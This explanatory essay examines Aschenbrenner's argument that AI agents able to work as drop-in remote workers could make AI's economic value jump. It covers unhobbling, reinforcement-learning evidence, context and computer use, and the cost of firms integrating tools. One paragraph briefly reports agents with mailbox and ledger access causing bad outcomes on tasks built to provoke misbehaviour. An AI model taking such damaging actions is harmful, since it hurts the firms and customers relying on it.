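# AI agents as drop-in remote workers, and whether their economic value would arrive in a jump

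## The argument and the terms it uses

A drop-in remote worker is an AI system that a firm could take on much like a new employee, and that could then do a whole computer-based job. The phrase comes from a debate about whether AI's economic value will arrive gradually, as firms learn to use it, or abruptly, once AI systems can fill a post. The case for an abrupt rise comes from *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. Aschenbrenner thought that GPT-4, the best model at the time, already had the raw intelligence to do a good part of many people's jobs, but that a handful of fixable limits kept it from doing so.

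### One job, three arrangements

A clerk at a wholesale firm might use a chatbot to help chase overdue invoices. She exports a list of late payers from the accounts software, pastes part of it into a chat window and asks for a polite reminder. The chatbot returns a draft within seconds, which she corrects, copies into an email and sends. She then notes the date in the ledger and starts on the next customer. The chatbot saves her some typing, but she still does every step that involves the firm's own systems.

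An agent takes over some of those steps. The clerk, or more likely someone in IT, connects it to the ledger and the mailbox and writes instructions to send reminders after 30 days and leave disputed invoices alone. The clerk then tells it to clear this week's list. The agent looks up the balances, writes and sends the reminders, and records what it sent, without further prompting. She checks the results, handles the disputes, and gives the agent its next task on Monday.

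A drop-in remote worker replaces the clerk. The finance manager opens an account for the AI on the firm's systems, gives it the previous clerk's notes and corrects its early mistakes, as she would with any new hire. It learns from old correspondence that one large customer always pays on the tenth. It checks with the sales team before pressing a client for payment when the client's contract is up for renewal, and it spends three weeks sorting out a backlog without being told how. The manager hears from it about as often as she would from a person in the role.

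All three arrangements can run on a language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. This training enables it to write, summarise, answer questions and produce computer code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the broader label "general-purpose AI" for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. That breadth matters because even a modest job involves different kinds of tasks.

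A chatbot is a language model that answers messages in short exchanges and leaves the user to act on the answers. Developers turn it into an agent by adding parts around the model. *Ask ChatGPT* (2025), a guide to the pitfalls of chatbots for individual users, lists memory, external tools, search engines and reasoning capabilities. The word "agent" has no settled meaning. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) uses a working definition of an agent as a system powered by a language model that can plan and act towards goals over multiple rounds.

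Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, needed something they could check, because they were choosing which products to document. They ended up with 30, and required four properties of each:

- Autonomy: the system does most of the work itself, though it may still rely on the user for critical decisions.
- Goal complexity: it accepts a high-level objective without step-by-step instructions, and can reliably make at least three tool calls by itself. A tool call is an instruction from the model to another program, such as a search engine or a database.
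- Interaction with its environment: it can change things on a computer as well as read them.
- Generality: it copes with vague instructions and adapts to new tasks.

The invoice agent meets the low threshold of three tool calls by looking up one balance, sending one email and updating one line of the ledger, whereas a drop-in remote worker has to keep working for weeks. "Agent" therefore covers a wide range of systems, and a firm that reports using agents may be nowhere near replacing a clerk. One difference across that range is whether the agent recognises when a situation exceeds its competence and hands over to a human, as most managers would expect of a new clerk in the first week. *Agents of Chaos* uses a six-level scale of autonomy from Mirsky, in which a level-two agent can carry out well-defined pieces of work but only agents at level three and above can also recognise when to hand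 over.

Remote work here means work that a person could do entirely from home with digital tools, a computer and an internet connection, following the research group Epoch AI's definition. An invoice clerk's job qualifies even if she commutes to an office every day, while loading lorries does not. Aschenbrenner treats remote jobs and "cognitive" jobs as more or less the same set, but they overlap less than that suggests. Surgeons and primary-school teachers, for example, do cognitive work whose core cannot be done from home.

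He pictures the drop-in remote worker as an agent that joins the company, goes through onboarding like a human recruit, messages colleagues on Slack and uses the firm's software. Given a big project, it goes away for weeks and returns with it finished. This description includes requirements for both what the agent can do and how it starts work. Products sold under similar names do not necessarily meet either requirement. In August 2026, for example, a Boston company began offering agents for set roles such as recruitment and project management under the name "Digital Direct Reports" (Mitchell, 2026, *CollectivIQ launches AI workers for workplace roles*).

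### The "sonic boom" passage

Aschenbrenner's argument about economic value is a four-sentence paragraph in the essay that begins with "By the way". It comes right after he explains how he expects chatbots to turn into agents through "unhobbling", his word for changes that release abilities a model already has, such as letting it reason step by step or use a computer. He writes that the importance of unhobbling "might lead to a somewhat interesting 'sonic boom' effect" in commercial applications.

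According to the passage, models that fall between the chatbots of 2024 and the drop-in remote worker will take "tons of schlep" before anyone gets economic value from them. Schlep is tedious labour, which here means changing workflows and building infrastructure. The drop-in remote worker will be "dramatically easier to integrate", since a firm can just drop it in. The conclusion is that it "seems plausible that the schlep will take longer than the unhobbling". Firms would then still be integrating the earlier models when drop-in remote workers become able to automate a large number of jobs, so "the jump in economic value generated could be somewhat discontinuous".

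He does not explain the image. Presumably he had in mind an aircraft that outruns its own sound, so that a listener on the ground hears nothing and then hears it all at once. The image is stronger than his claim. He uses "could" and "somewhat" in his conclusion, and calls the comparison of speeds only "plausible". But he says without hedging that intermediate models *will* need a lot of integration and that drop-in workers *will* need much less.

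A second version appears in a footnote to the chapter on investment, attached to a forecast of fast-growing AI revenue. There Aschenbrenner calls the time that technology takes to spread "a big uncertainty for me". In his example, a firm has to remake a whole workflow to get a 25% productivity gain from a chatbot. With a drop-in remote worker, the same firm could substitute the AI directly for an engineer instead of training its engineers on a new tool. The result may be "some discontinuity in economic value and revenue generated", depending on how quickly developers can unhobble the models.

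In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, released with the essay, Aschenbrenner said that intermediate models could do much of the work in principle, but that people have to adopt them first. A coding assistant, for example, makes a software engineer more productive only if the engineer uses it. He said a more capable system removes that obstacle, so "a bit of overkill" in ability might make the transition easy. He also thought that start-ups building products around current models were "betting on stagnation", because drop-in remote workers would arrive and make their integration work worthless.

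Few readers seem to have taken the passage as central. Axios left the sonic boom out of its ten takeaways from the essay in June 2024, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*. It also noted that Aschenbrenner was by then an AI investor and "not a disinterested party". His fund lost most of its value in July 2026 and returned the next month with a $400 million bet, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value*.

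### The four premises

Taken apart, the reasoning has four premises.

1. Unhobbling will soon turn AI models into drop-in remote workers.
2. Intermediate models, which are more useful than early chatbots but cannot yet hold down a job, need a lot of integration work before they yield much value.
3. Drop-in remote workers need far less integration work.
4. Integrating the intermediate models takes longer than the unhobbling.

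If all four hold, the economic value of AI jumps when drop-in remote workers arrive, meaning it rises far more than the earlier trend would predict for the same period.

"Soon" in premise 1 meant about 2027. Aschenbrenner listed three things that developers still had to supply: a way to give the model the background knowledge a new employee picks up in the first month, the ability to work on one problem for a long time, and the ability to use a computer. He told Patel that teaching a model to plan and to correct its own errors over long stretches might take six months to three years. He also acknowledged that the project could stall and leave the world with "merely expert chatbots, rather than expert coworkers". Other forecasters have used his milestone but not his date. In a later interview, Patel asked the researcher Ege Erdil when he expected a drop-in remote worker, and Erdil said perhaps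 around 2045.

Premises 2 and 3 depend on what integration work includes. At the wholesale firm, somebody has to clean up the customer records, connect the ledger, and decide what the AI may send without approval and who is responsible if a reminder goes to the wrong customer. Then the clerk has to learn a different way of working. Part of this work is onboarding cost, the effort of giving a single new worker, human or AI, the access, context and training for a job. In effect, premise 3 is that a drop-in remote worker would need almost no integration work beyond onboarding. The term "drop-in" implies this, but a model could be good enough to do the clerk's work without being that easy to take on.

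Premise 4 compares how fast firms reorganise with how fast AI developers improve their models. Without it, the other premises produce no jump. If firms could absorb each generation of models before the next one came out, they would gain the value of each generation in turn, and drop-in remote workers would add to a total that was already climbing. The argument needs a backlog, meaning years in which models could have produced much more value than firms got out of them. It needs premise 3 just as much, because a drop-in worker that required the same rebuilding as earlier models would be delayed in the same way.

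### What the argument does not require

The four premises don't require a sudden leap in what AI can do. Models could improve by equal steps every year and eventually become good enough for a firm to give one a job without first reorganizing its work. Aschenbrenner did expect rapid progress, and elsewhere in the essay he writes of "step-changes" in usefulness, but the sonic boom depends on capable AI workers arriving before firms have finished integrating the earlier tools.

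The argument also doesn't require superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The drop-in remote worker is roughly as good as a competent employee, and Aschenbrenner describes the underlying models it would need as "possibly not even that much better" than GPT-4. The argument doesn't cover physical work. He accepts that robotics might take longer, and that regulation or social choice could slow the use of AI in medicine and law. He speaks at one point of automating every job that people could do remotely, but the conclusion requires automating only "a large number" of them. He gives no figure for the size of the jump.

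Aschenbrenner is much better known for a different claim, that AI will speed up AI research. He argues that AI researchers can do their job entirely on computers, so a good enough model could do it too. By 2027 the leading companies might have enough chips to run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers. These could make a decade of progress in algorithms in a year or less, which would increase effective compute (computing power used in training, adjusted upwards for more efficient algorithms) at least 100,000-fold and soon lead to superintelligence.

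That is a feedback loop inside a few laboratories, in which better AI builds better AI. It needs no outside customers, and Aschenbrenner stresses that automating AI research alone would be enough. The sonic boom concerns other businesses, such as wholesalers, insurers and law firms, deciding whether an AI is worth the trouble of adopting. Either could happen without the other. A laboratory might automate its own research while most offices were still connecting last year's model to their ledgers, or AI clerks might spread quickly through those offices while a shortage of chips for experiments kept research slow. Premise 4 connects the two claims, because automated research would probably shorten the unhobbling and leave firms even less time to use the intermediate models.

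## What unhobbling is and how much it adds

Premise 1 is that unhobbling will soon turn AI models into drop-in remote workers. Aschenbrenner treats unhobbling as one source of AI progress, alongside more training compute and more efficient algorithms, and calls it the hardest of the three to quantify. He gives the example of a person who has to answer a difficult maths problem with the first thing that comes to mind. Most people would fail, but most would do much better with a scratchpad and a few minutes. Developers had language models answer immediately until about 2022, when researchers showed that the same models gave far better answers when prompted to write out their steps, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting.

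### What counts as unhobbling

More training compute means a bigger training run. GPT-4's run used roughly 3,000 to 10,000 times as much raw compute as GPT-2's had four years earlier, according to Epoch AI estimates cited by Aschenbrenner. A more efficient algorithm gets more out of the same run. A method that reaches the old performance with a tenth of the compute is equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute. Both improve the base model, which is the model after its initial training on text but before it is shaped into a product.

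Unhobbling covers changes made after the base model is trained. Aschenbrenner's examples include training the model on people's ratings of its answers, chain of thought, and access to tools such as a web browser. He also lists scaffolding, a program around the model that might have one copy make a plan, another propose solutions and a third criticise them. These changes often take only a small fraction of the computing used to train the base model.

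His list is something of a catch-all. It also includes longer context, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, although that depends partly on how the developer designs and trains the base model. Aschenbrenner describes more context as "effectively a large compute efficiency gain", which would put it in his category of algorithmic efficiency. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) gives a clearer definition. It counts any technique that improves a model after its initial development, and sorts these techniques into tools, prompts, scaffolding, ways of choosing among several candidate answers, and better data for further training. Under that definition, one can hold the base model fixed and see how much a technique adds.

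Defining unhobbling by timing still leaves a problem for forecasters. If the word covers whatever holds a model back, any agent that fails at a job can be called still hobbled, and no failure can count against the forecast. Aschenbrenner's version avoids this to a fair extent because he named in advance the three things he thought were missing. Anyone can check whether developers have supplied them and whether the resulting agent can do a job.

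### Released or taught?

Training on office software is a hard case for the definition of unhobbling, because it could release an ability the model already had or teach it a new one. Suppose a developer builds a practice copy of the wholesale firm's accounting program, has the model attempt thousands of bookkeeping tasks in it, and scores each attempt by whether the right entries end up in the ledger. Reinforcement learning then makes the higher-scoring kinds of attempt more likely.

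The answer affects how fast unhobbling can go. If the ability is latent, a modest amount of training might bring it out across hundreds of kinds of office job at about the same time. If developers have to teach it, they may need to work through the jobs one after another. Firms would then have more time to put the intermediate models to use, which would cast doubt on Premise 4.

One way to test whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable is to give the base model many tries at problems that only the trained model solves on the first attempt. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) did this with 29 school-level maths problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model succeeded on about 24% of single random attempts and solved all 29 problems within 64 attempts. Training had made occasional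 successes reliable, though the same work found that longer training could modestly improve reasoning. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, the model became more dependable but slightly narrower: first-attempt accuracy rose by about two percentage points, while the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts fell by about three. Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities "remains debated", according to *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026).

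Most of this evidence comes from problems that a model answers in one go. An agent's later steps often depend on what it found in earlier ones, so repeated guessing may not make up for poor technique. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) gave a small model a search tool and trained it on 200 general-knowledge questions. Some required two searches in sequence, such as finding out who directed a film and then that director's nationality. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 new questions of this sort, the model solved 77 at least once before the training and 81 afterwards, gaining five questions and losing one.

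Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning teaches agents new capabilities when a task requires such chains, but a difference of five questions against one is weak evidence. On 100 maths problems that the training did not cover, three also moved in each direction, presumably by chance. Their comparison with imitation is stronger. When they trained the same starting model to copy expert solutions to the same 200 questions, it solved only 73 of the sequential ones. The model trained by reinforcement learning solved nine that the imitation-trained model never did, while the reverse was true of only one.

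*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) argues that the dispute has no general answer because the answer depends on what the base model can already do. It proposes measuring two things before training, which are how often the model produces a complete correct solution within a feasible number of attempts and whether it can carry out each step by itself. In the ledger example, if the model already clears the week's invoices in one attempt out of twenty, reinforcement learning can make that routine, which is unhobbling in the plain sense. If it can read a balance, fill in a form and write a reminder but never gets through the whole list, training has to teach it to combine those steps. If it can't find the right field on the screen, the developer will probably have to teach that basic skill with examples first.

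A model that can perform each step of a task may still be unable to learn the whole task through reinforcement learning. In Qu's experiments with three small models, some versions that reliably performed every step learned nothing from this training, because they never produced a complete solution that could be rewarded. They began to learn after being given a modest number of worked examples of the full sequence.

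Aschenbrenner seems to have had something like this in mind for long projects. In his main text he says the model "already has most of the raw capabilities" and needs only a few extra skills to put them together. In a footnote he adds that acquiring those skills "will require a new kind of training", because hardly anyone has put a month of their own working thoughts on the internet. These statements are consistent if the model can do the individual steps of a project but can't yet string them together. In that case "unhobbling" is a less apt word, because it suggests that the model already has the whole ability and only needs a restraint removed.

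### Measuring the gain in training compute

A percentage point on a maths test is not comparable with a percentage point on a test of web browsing. Davidson and colleagues therefore converted improvements into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to produce the same improvement. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Train a model with an amount of compute C and record its score.
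2. Apply the technique to that model and record the new, higher score.
3. Estimate C′, the compute that would reach the higher score without the technique.
4. Divide C′ by C.

One of their examples concerns school maths problems. Researchers had a model propose 100 solutions to each problem, and a second model, trained as a "verifier", picked the one most likely to be correct. With this method, a model of about 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) outscored a model of 175 billion parameters without it. Both had trained on the same amount of text, so their training compute was proportional to their size, and the larger model had used about 26 times as much. The method therefore improved the small model's score by more than a 26-fold increase in training compute would have. Training the verifier took only around 0.05% of the compute used in the original training, but producing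 each answer took about 200 times as much compute as before. This extra compute for every answer offset much of the saving in training.

Epoch AI later applied the same idea to o1, a model that reasoned before answering, which OpenAI released a few months after Aschenbrenner's essay. Epoch fitted a curve relating the training compute of OpenAI's ordinary models to their scores on PhD-level science questions. According to the curve, an ordinary model would need about nine times the compute used to train GPT-4o, o1's presumed starting point, to match o1. Across several tests and pairs of models, the estimates ranged from no gain to 100-fold, with a central figure of about tenfold. A comparison of two Claude models suggested that roughly half of the gain came from the training and half from letting the model think for longer.

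A range from 1 to 100 suggests how loose the unit is. Davidson and colleagues found that giving one model a set of tools was worth more than a 20-fold increase in compute on factual and mathematical questions, but nothing on translation, even though one of the tools was a translator. Further training on scientific papers, combined with a majority vote among the model's answers, was equivalent to a six-fold increase on an easy maths test and a 1.2 million-fold increase on a hard one, a figure they considered implausible. The number also depends on the starting point. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) shows why a multiplier can change with the size of the training run, so a figure from small models may be misleading for large ones.

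Estimates of algorithmic progress have the same problem as estimates of unhobbling. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of how fast algorithms improve, all about three- or fourfold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, bases its 60-fold estimate on how quickly the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) partly addresses the problem by estimating each model's general capability from many tests at once, so that the result depends less on any single test. It then looks either for later models that reach the same level with less compute or for more capable models trained on the same amount.

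The more serious difficulty for premise 1 is that compute-equivalent gain is undefined when a technique makes a task possible for the first time. A language model with no access to a mailbox will never send an invoice reminder, however much compute goes into its training, so C′ doesn't exist. Davidson and colleagues recognised this, gave no figure for several kinds of agent, and suggested comparing one agent with another instead. But most of the changes needed to turn a chatbot into a remote worker are of this kind. Compute-equivalent gains are therefore a poor guide to how close a model is to holding down a job, though they are reasonable evidence that changes after initial training matter a great deal.

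### The evidence Aschenbrenner had

Aschenbrenner relied on two measurements, both now mainly of historical interest. One was a survey by Davidson and colleagues, which he summarised as showing gains of 5 to 30 times on many benchmarks. In the survey, they estimated gains of more than 5 times for most techniques and more than 20 times for some, and warned that researchers tend to publish comparisons that favour their own methods.

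The other came from METR (2024), an organisation that tests what AI models can do. It assembled 195 tasks for agents, such as repairing a faulty server, building a simple website or answering a question that required browsing. Aschenbrenner reported that the success rate of agents built on one base model, GPT-4, rose from 5% to 20% with the version OpenAI first released, and then to nearly 40% with better training, tools and scaffolding.

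About three quarters of that improvement came from OpenAI's own further training, which raised the success rate from 5% to 30% by June 2023. METR then added tools to the further-trained model, rewrote the prompts, and had the agent generate eight possible actions at each step and choose the best. These changes raised the rate only to 38%, a difference small enough to be chance. Two popular open-source agent programs did worse than METR's simplest one with the same model.

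METR thought it might have overestimated the gain, because its staff had spent only a day or two trying to make the base model work as an agent and had left out some kinds of task on which a test agent never succeeded. It also thought it might have underestimated the gain, among other reasons because it could not retrain the model freely. Subject to those reservations, OpenAI's training improved results about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 in METR's best agent. That is decent support for Aschenbrenner's view that unhobbling had mattered about as much as growth in compute or in algorithmic efficiency, each of which he put at roughly threefold a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, that improvements after initial training were adding a further threefold a year.

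### Onboarding through context and notes

The first missing ingredient Aschenbrenner named was onboarding, which he suggested very long context could provide. GPT-3 could take in about 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and GPT-4 up to 32,000. By the time he wrote, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could take in more than a million. With a dictionary and a grammar in its context, Gemini could translate into a language that hardly appears on the internet.

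The context window has not necessarily grown since then. Claude Fable 5.1, one of Anthropic's 2026 models, also takes a million tokens, according to iGeeksBlog's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.1 with stronger coding and lower cache costs*. But models have become better at using what is in the window. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch document for a model released in September 2026, includes a test of retrieving the right item from among several similar ones in a long text. On texts of half a million to a million tokens, Astra scored 96.3%, compared with 73.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

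A million tokens is perhaps 750,000 English words, and a wholesaler's correspondence can easily exceed that. Developers have therefore given models ways to keep notes. In Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, Astra can write notes that carry over when the context window fills up, and can search the earlier material for details it left out of them. Previous versions had to compress their work into a summary each time, which could lose why an earlier fix had failed. OpenAI introduced the feature as experimental and planned to make it the default within weeks. Anthropic had its model Claude Fable 5 play a strategy card game with and without files for storing notes, and found that the files improved its play three times as much as they did for the earlier Opus 4.8.

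Giving an agent all this background costs money because the agent typically sends the same material to the model at every step. TechSpot reports that Anthropic cut the price of rereading stored text from $1 to $0.25 per million tokens with Fable 5.1. Rereading a full window a hundred times during a job would then cost $25 instead of $100. Anthropic expected the total bill for work that relies heavily on agents to fall by up to 45%.

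The tools for getting onboarding documents into a model's context are largely in place. But notes and search don't change the model itself, and it is much less clear whether they can substitute for learning on the job.

### Working for longer

Aschenbrenner's second ingredient was more computation at the time of use. He thought that GPT-4 could reason coherently for a few hundred tokens before it lost its way or got stuck. Assuming that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute and works 40 hours a week, he translated longer stretches into human time:

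| Tokens the model can use coherently | Equivalent human working time |
| --- | --- |
| Hundreds | A few minutes (ChatGPT in 2024) |
| Thousands | Half an hour |
| Tens of thousands | Half a workday |
| Hundreds of thousands | A workweek |
| Millions | Several months |

The table spans a 10,000-fold increase from top to bottom. Aschenbrenner guessed that this might be worth as much as a 1,000-fold increase in training compute, though he acknowledged that the estimate was rough. He extrapolated from research on the board game Hex, in which a small program with more time to think could match a much larger one.

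Developers report that their models have reached the bottom row. Anthropic says that Fable 5, launched in June 2026, stays focused across millions of tokens on long tasks. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, spent more than a week on a genomics project with only high-level guidance from people. It assembled data on cells from 138 animal species, then designed and trained a specialised model to recognise cells that play the same role in different animals. The payments company Stripe told Anthropic that Fable 5 took a day to make a change across 50 million lines of code that would have taken a team more than two months.

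This is a striking success for the forecast, since a reader in 2024 could reasonably have objected that keeping the model on track was the whole problem and that Aschenbrenner had only restated it. His conversion of tokens into human time is less reliable. Fable 5.1 can produce up to 128,000 tokens in a single response, which at his rate comes to 21 hours of human thought, but the length of a response doesn't show that it contains half a week's work. Models also use tokens for things that people do without words, such as working out where to click. Tests that time human experts on the same tasks are a better guide to how much work a model can take on.

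### Using a computer

Aschenbrenner called computer use the most straightforward of the three. He expected developers to stop adding tools one at a time and "simply enable models to use a computer like a human would", including joining video calls and reading shared documents.

Astra can do a good part of this. OpenAI says it can fill in online forms, update customer records, organise a calendar, and install and test software. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of tasks in ordinary desktop programs, Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. The scoring gives partial credit, so Astra may have fully completed fewer than 72.6% of the tasks. OpenAI also says its staff used Astra before launch to turn three hours of footage from several cameras into a promotional video.

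An agent with access to a mailbox and a ledger can also do damage. On computer tasks that OpenAI selected to provoke misbehaviour, the rate of bad outcomes fell from 22% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 2.4% with Astra. A finance manager might still hesitate at 2.4%, though the rate is presumably lower on ordinary invoices. Astra was off by default for business customers, and an administrator had to enable it.

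Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Fortune (2026) that computer use could mark the start of the era of artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI once defined as a system able to do all economically valuable work at least as well as people. He also said that it had come in bits and pieces rather than in the one big moment he had predicted. The record of computer use supports him on the second point, because a model that completes more of its desktop tasks in half the time is a substantial improvement on the last one but still the same kind of product.

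### One skill at a time?

OpenAI attributes Astra's progress in office work partly to "targeted training for professional environments". A sceptic could argue that if laboratories have to train models for spreadsheets, then for legal drafting, then for customer records, they are not removing a general handicap. A wholesaler with unusual software may then wait a long time for a model trained to use it.

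Some research supports this. Zhai and colleagues found that search training had no net effect on their model's maths. Epoch AI found that training for reasoning helped most in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer and so give a clear signal for improvement. It helped little on a test of creative writing, and OpenAI reportedly saw minimal gains in personal writing and editing from the first version of o1.

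But some abilities clearly do carry over. Epoch AI found that reasoning brought at least some improvement on about nine-tenths of the benchmarks it examined, although benchmarks tend to favour questions with checkable answers. Anthropic reports that models of Fable 5's class predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell better than specialised protein models did, without being explicitly trained for the task. Fable 5 also finished the video game *Pokémon FireRed* from screenshots alone, while earlier Claude models had struggled even with extra tools to help them. On ARC-AGI-3, which tests how efficiently a model can learn to solve unfamiliar environments, OpenAI reports 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

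The last result is hard to reconcile with the idea that models can do only what developers have specifically trained them to do. But it doesn't show that a model could take over a job it hadn't been prepared for, because a puzzle environment has a definite solution and usually indicates when the player has reached it. The direct test would be to try a model on an occupation that its developer had left out of training altogether.

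Most likely, general improvements give a model much of the ability a new job requires and targeted training supplies the rest, more quickly where success is easy to check. An agent can find out the same day whether a ledger balances, but it may not learn whether it was wise to press a long-standing customer for payment until the contract comes up for renewal. If so, AI models will become drop-in workers for some jobs well before others, and any jump in their economic value would be spread over the years in between.

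## Why new tools take firms years to put to use

Premise 2 is that intermediate models need a lot of integration work before they yield much value. Aschenbrenner asserts this in a single sentence. Economists have studied the same problem with earlier technologies, and their evidence mostly supports him. But that evidence comes from factories and large companies, whereas chatbots first caught on with individuals.

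### What the work consists of

If the wholesaler wants an AI tool to do part of the invoice chasing while the clerk keeps her job, the firm has five kinds of work to do.

- Finding uses: someone who knows both the business and the tool has to work out that payment reminders are a good candidate and that credit limits are not.
- Connecting data: the tool needs balances, contact details and a record of disputes, which may sit in three systems that spell the customers' names differently.
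- Rebuilding the workflow: faster reminders achieve little if the sales team still takes a week to confirm which invoices are in dispute.
- Checking outputs: someone has to test the tool beforehand and keep reading a sample of its emails afterwards.
- Retraining staff: the clerk learns to supervise reminders instead of writing them, and the sales team learns to record disputes where the tool will find them.

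Apart from the continuing checks, the firm pays for most of this once per workflow, whether ten invoices pass through it or ten thousand.

### When a workflow repays the cost

Suppose a firm spends F once to fit a tool into a workflow, then saves S a year after paying for the tool and for checking its output. The firm recovers F in F/S years. Ignoring interest, the investment is worth making only if the arrangement lasts longer than that before new software or a change in the business forces the firm to redo it.

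Here are some invented figures for the wholesaler, with staff time at $40 an hour. The small workflows are jobs like updating one supplier's price list or filling in one country's customs form.

| | Invoice chasing | Each of 40 small workflows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hours saved per year | 600 | 25 |
| Annual saving (S) | $24,000 | $1,000 |
| One-off cost (F) | $30,000 | $8,000 |
| Payback time | 15 months | 8 years |

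If each arrangement lasts four years, the one for invoice chasing saves $96,000 and costs $30,000. One for a small workflow saves $4,000 and costs $8,000, so the firm sensibly leaves that workflow alone. Yet the 40 small workflows together would save $40,000 a year, more than invoice chasing does, so the firm saves only $24,000 of a possible $64,000 a year.

A somewhat better tool wouldn't change this. If it saved 40 hours on each small workflow instead of 25, the return would still be only $6,400. Cutting F below $4,000 would make all 40 worthwhile at once. Premise 3 is about whether agents do that.

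Fast progress in AI also gives firms a reason to wait. Suppose a workflow costs $30,000 to integrate and saves $10,000 a year. A manager who expects next year's tools to halve the integration cost will wait, because she gives up $10,000 in savings but avoids $15,000 in costs. Rapid improvement can therefore add to the backlog that the sonic boom argument depends on.

The model crudely treats each workflow as separate. Once someone has connected the ledger for invoice chasing, the next project that uses it costs less. But some gains come only when a firm changes many things together.

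### Getting hold of the data

In *The Great Data Integration Schlep* (2024), Sarah Constantin draws on her time at the software company Palantir in 2016 and 2017 to describe the work needed before a firm can analyse its records. Someone has to obtain the records, digitise whatever is on paper, put everything into a consistent format, and set up systems to store it. She had heard of a big aircraft manufacturer that kept its quality-test results as scans of handwritten forms.

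Obtaining the data mostly requires persuading people. According to Constantin, a vendor may find it easier to close a multi-million-dollar sale than to get the access it needs to deliver the product. Departments have contradictory security rules. Some employees fear that the tool will replace them or make their work look bad, and others are simply busy. One company expected vendors to spend over $1 million of their own money on a secure room for its data before it would sign a contract. Palantir dealt with these obstacles by sending at least a third of its staff to work at customers' sites. They won over the front-line workers and the top executives, then relied on both to press the reluctant managers in between.

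Cleaning the data takes judgement. Two identical columns of machine readings may be copies of one sensor's output, or they may come from two sensors that gave the same readings that day because of a setting. Only someone who knows the machine can tell which. Even after the data is cleaned, the finished product may go unused. At one of Palantir's customers, about ten data scientists produced a risk score for another department, but its head didn't believe in statistics and threw the score away, so in the cost model the project had a full F and an S of zero.

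This is one person's experience, mainly with large industrial firms that guard their data closely. Other sources suggest the problem is widespread. *Information Integration in the Enterprise*, which cites market figures for 2007, reports an estimate that combining information from different sources takes about 40% of large firms' IT budgets. According to *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, a typical enterprise has more than 5,000 operational data sources.

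Language models might make much of this easier, since they can read a scanned form or a badly laid out spreadsheet. Constantin found them disappointing at cleaning data, but her trials predate the agents of 2026. A reader of her essay who works in software replied that AI would speed up data integration by orders of magnitude and that firms would have the necessary connections within a few years. Two years later, the blog post *Integrating Data for AI* (2026) still calls the work "a hard slog", especially in organisations that manage their data poorly. This is thin evidence either way. But faster reading won't persuade a manager to hand over files, and Constantin's conclusion that AI will move "at the speed of human adaptation" rests largely on that kind of resistance.

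### Factories and electric motors

The best-known historical case is the electrification of American factories. Edison introduced central generating stations in 1881, but factories took some forty years to get most of their mechanical power from electricity. The economic historian Paul David compared electrification with the spread of computers in a 1990 article, *The Dynamo and the Computer*, and returned to it in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000). In what follows, the figures up to 1904 are David's, and the later ones are from David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999).

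| Year | Electric share of mechanical power in US factories |
| --- | --- |
| 1889 | Well under 0.5% |
| 1899 | About 5% |
| 1904 | 11% |
| 1919 | Just over 50% |
| 1929 | Nearly 80% |

Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, explains why the first electric motors changed factories so little. In a steam-powered factory, a single engine turned long iron shafts under the ceiling of each floor, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were running, and a broken shaft could stop a whole room. Early adopters replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts and belts. In 1895, one motor in the basement of a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, drove 1,200 looms this way. For factories that used a lot of power, steam often remained cheaper.

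Later, engineers gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. The large gains came with "unit drive", in which every machine has its own motor. Without overhead shafts, a firm could build a lighter, single-storey factory, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and alter one section without stopping the rest. David and Wright report that for about three decades, manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital had grown by less than 1% a year. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, and growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups.

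David attributed the delay mainly to the "unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants", in a passage that Pethokoukis (2023) quotes in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*. The old factory still worked, and a new one would cost F. Architects and engineers also had to work out the new layouts industry by industry. The clerk who pastes her late payers into a chat window is using a new tool in an old process, as Taftville did when it ran its old shafts with a new motor.

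Still, forty years overstates how long reorganisation took, because the electricity supply was still being developed for much of that time. David dates the main components of a universal supply system to about 1902. The real price of power fell by only 1.3% a year in the decade before that, compared with 10% a year from 1912 to 1920. In Aschenbrenner's terms, part of the delay was time spent on unhobbling. David and Wright also attribute some of the 1920s productivity gains to a separate change in the labour market. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, industrial wages rose much faster than prices, and employers had more reason to use their workers well.

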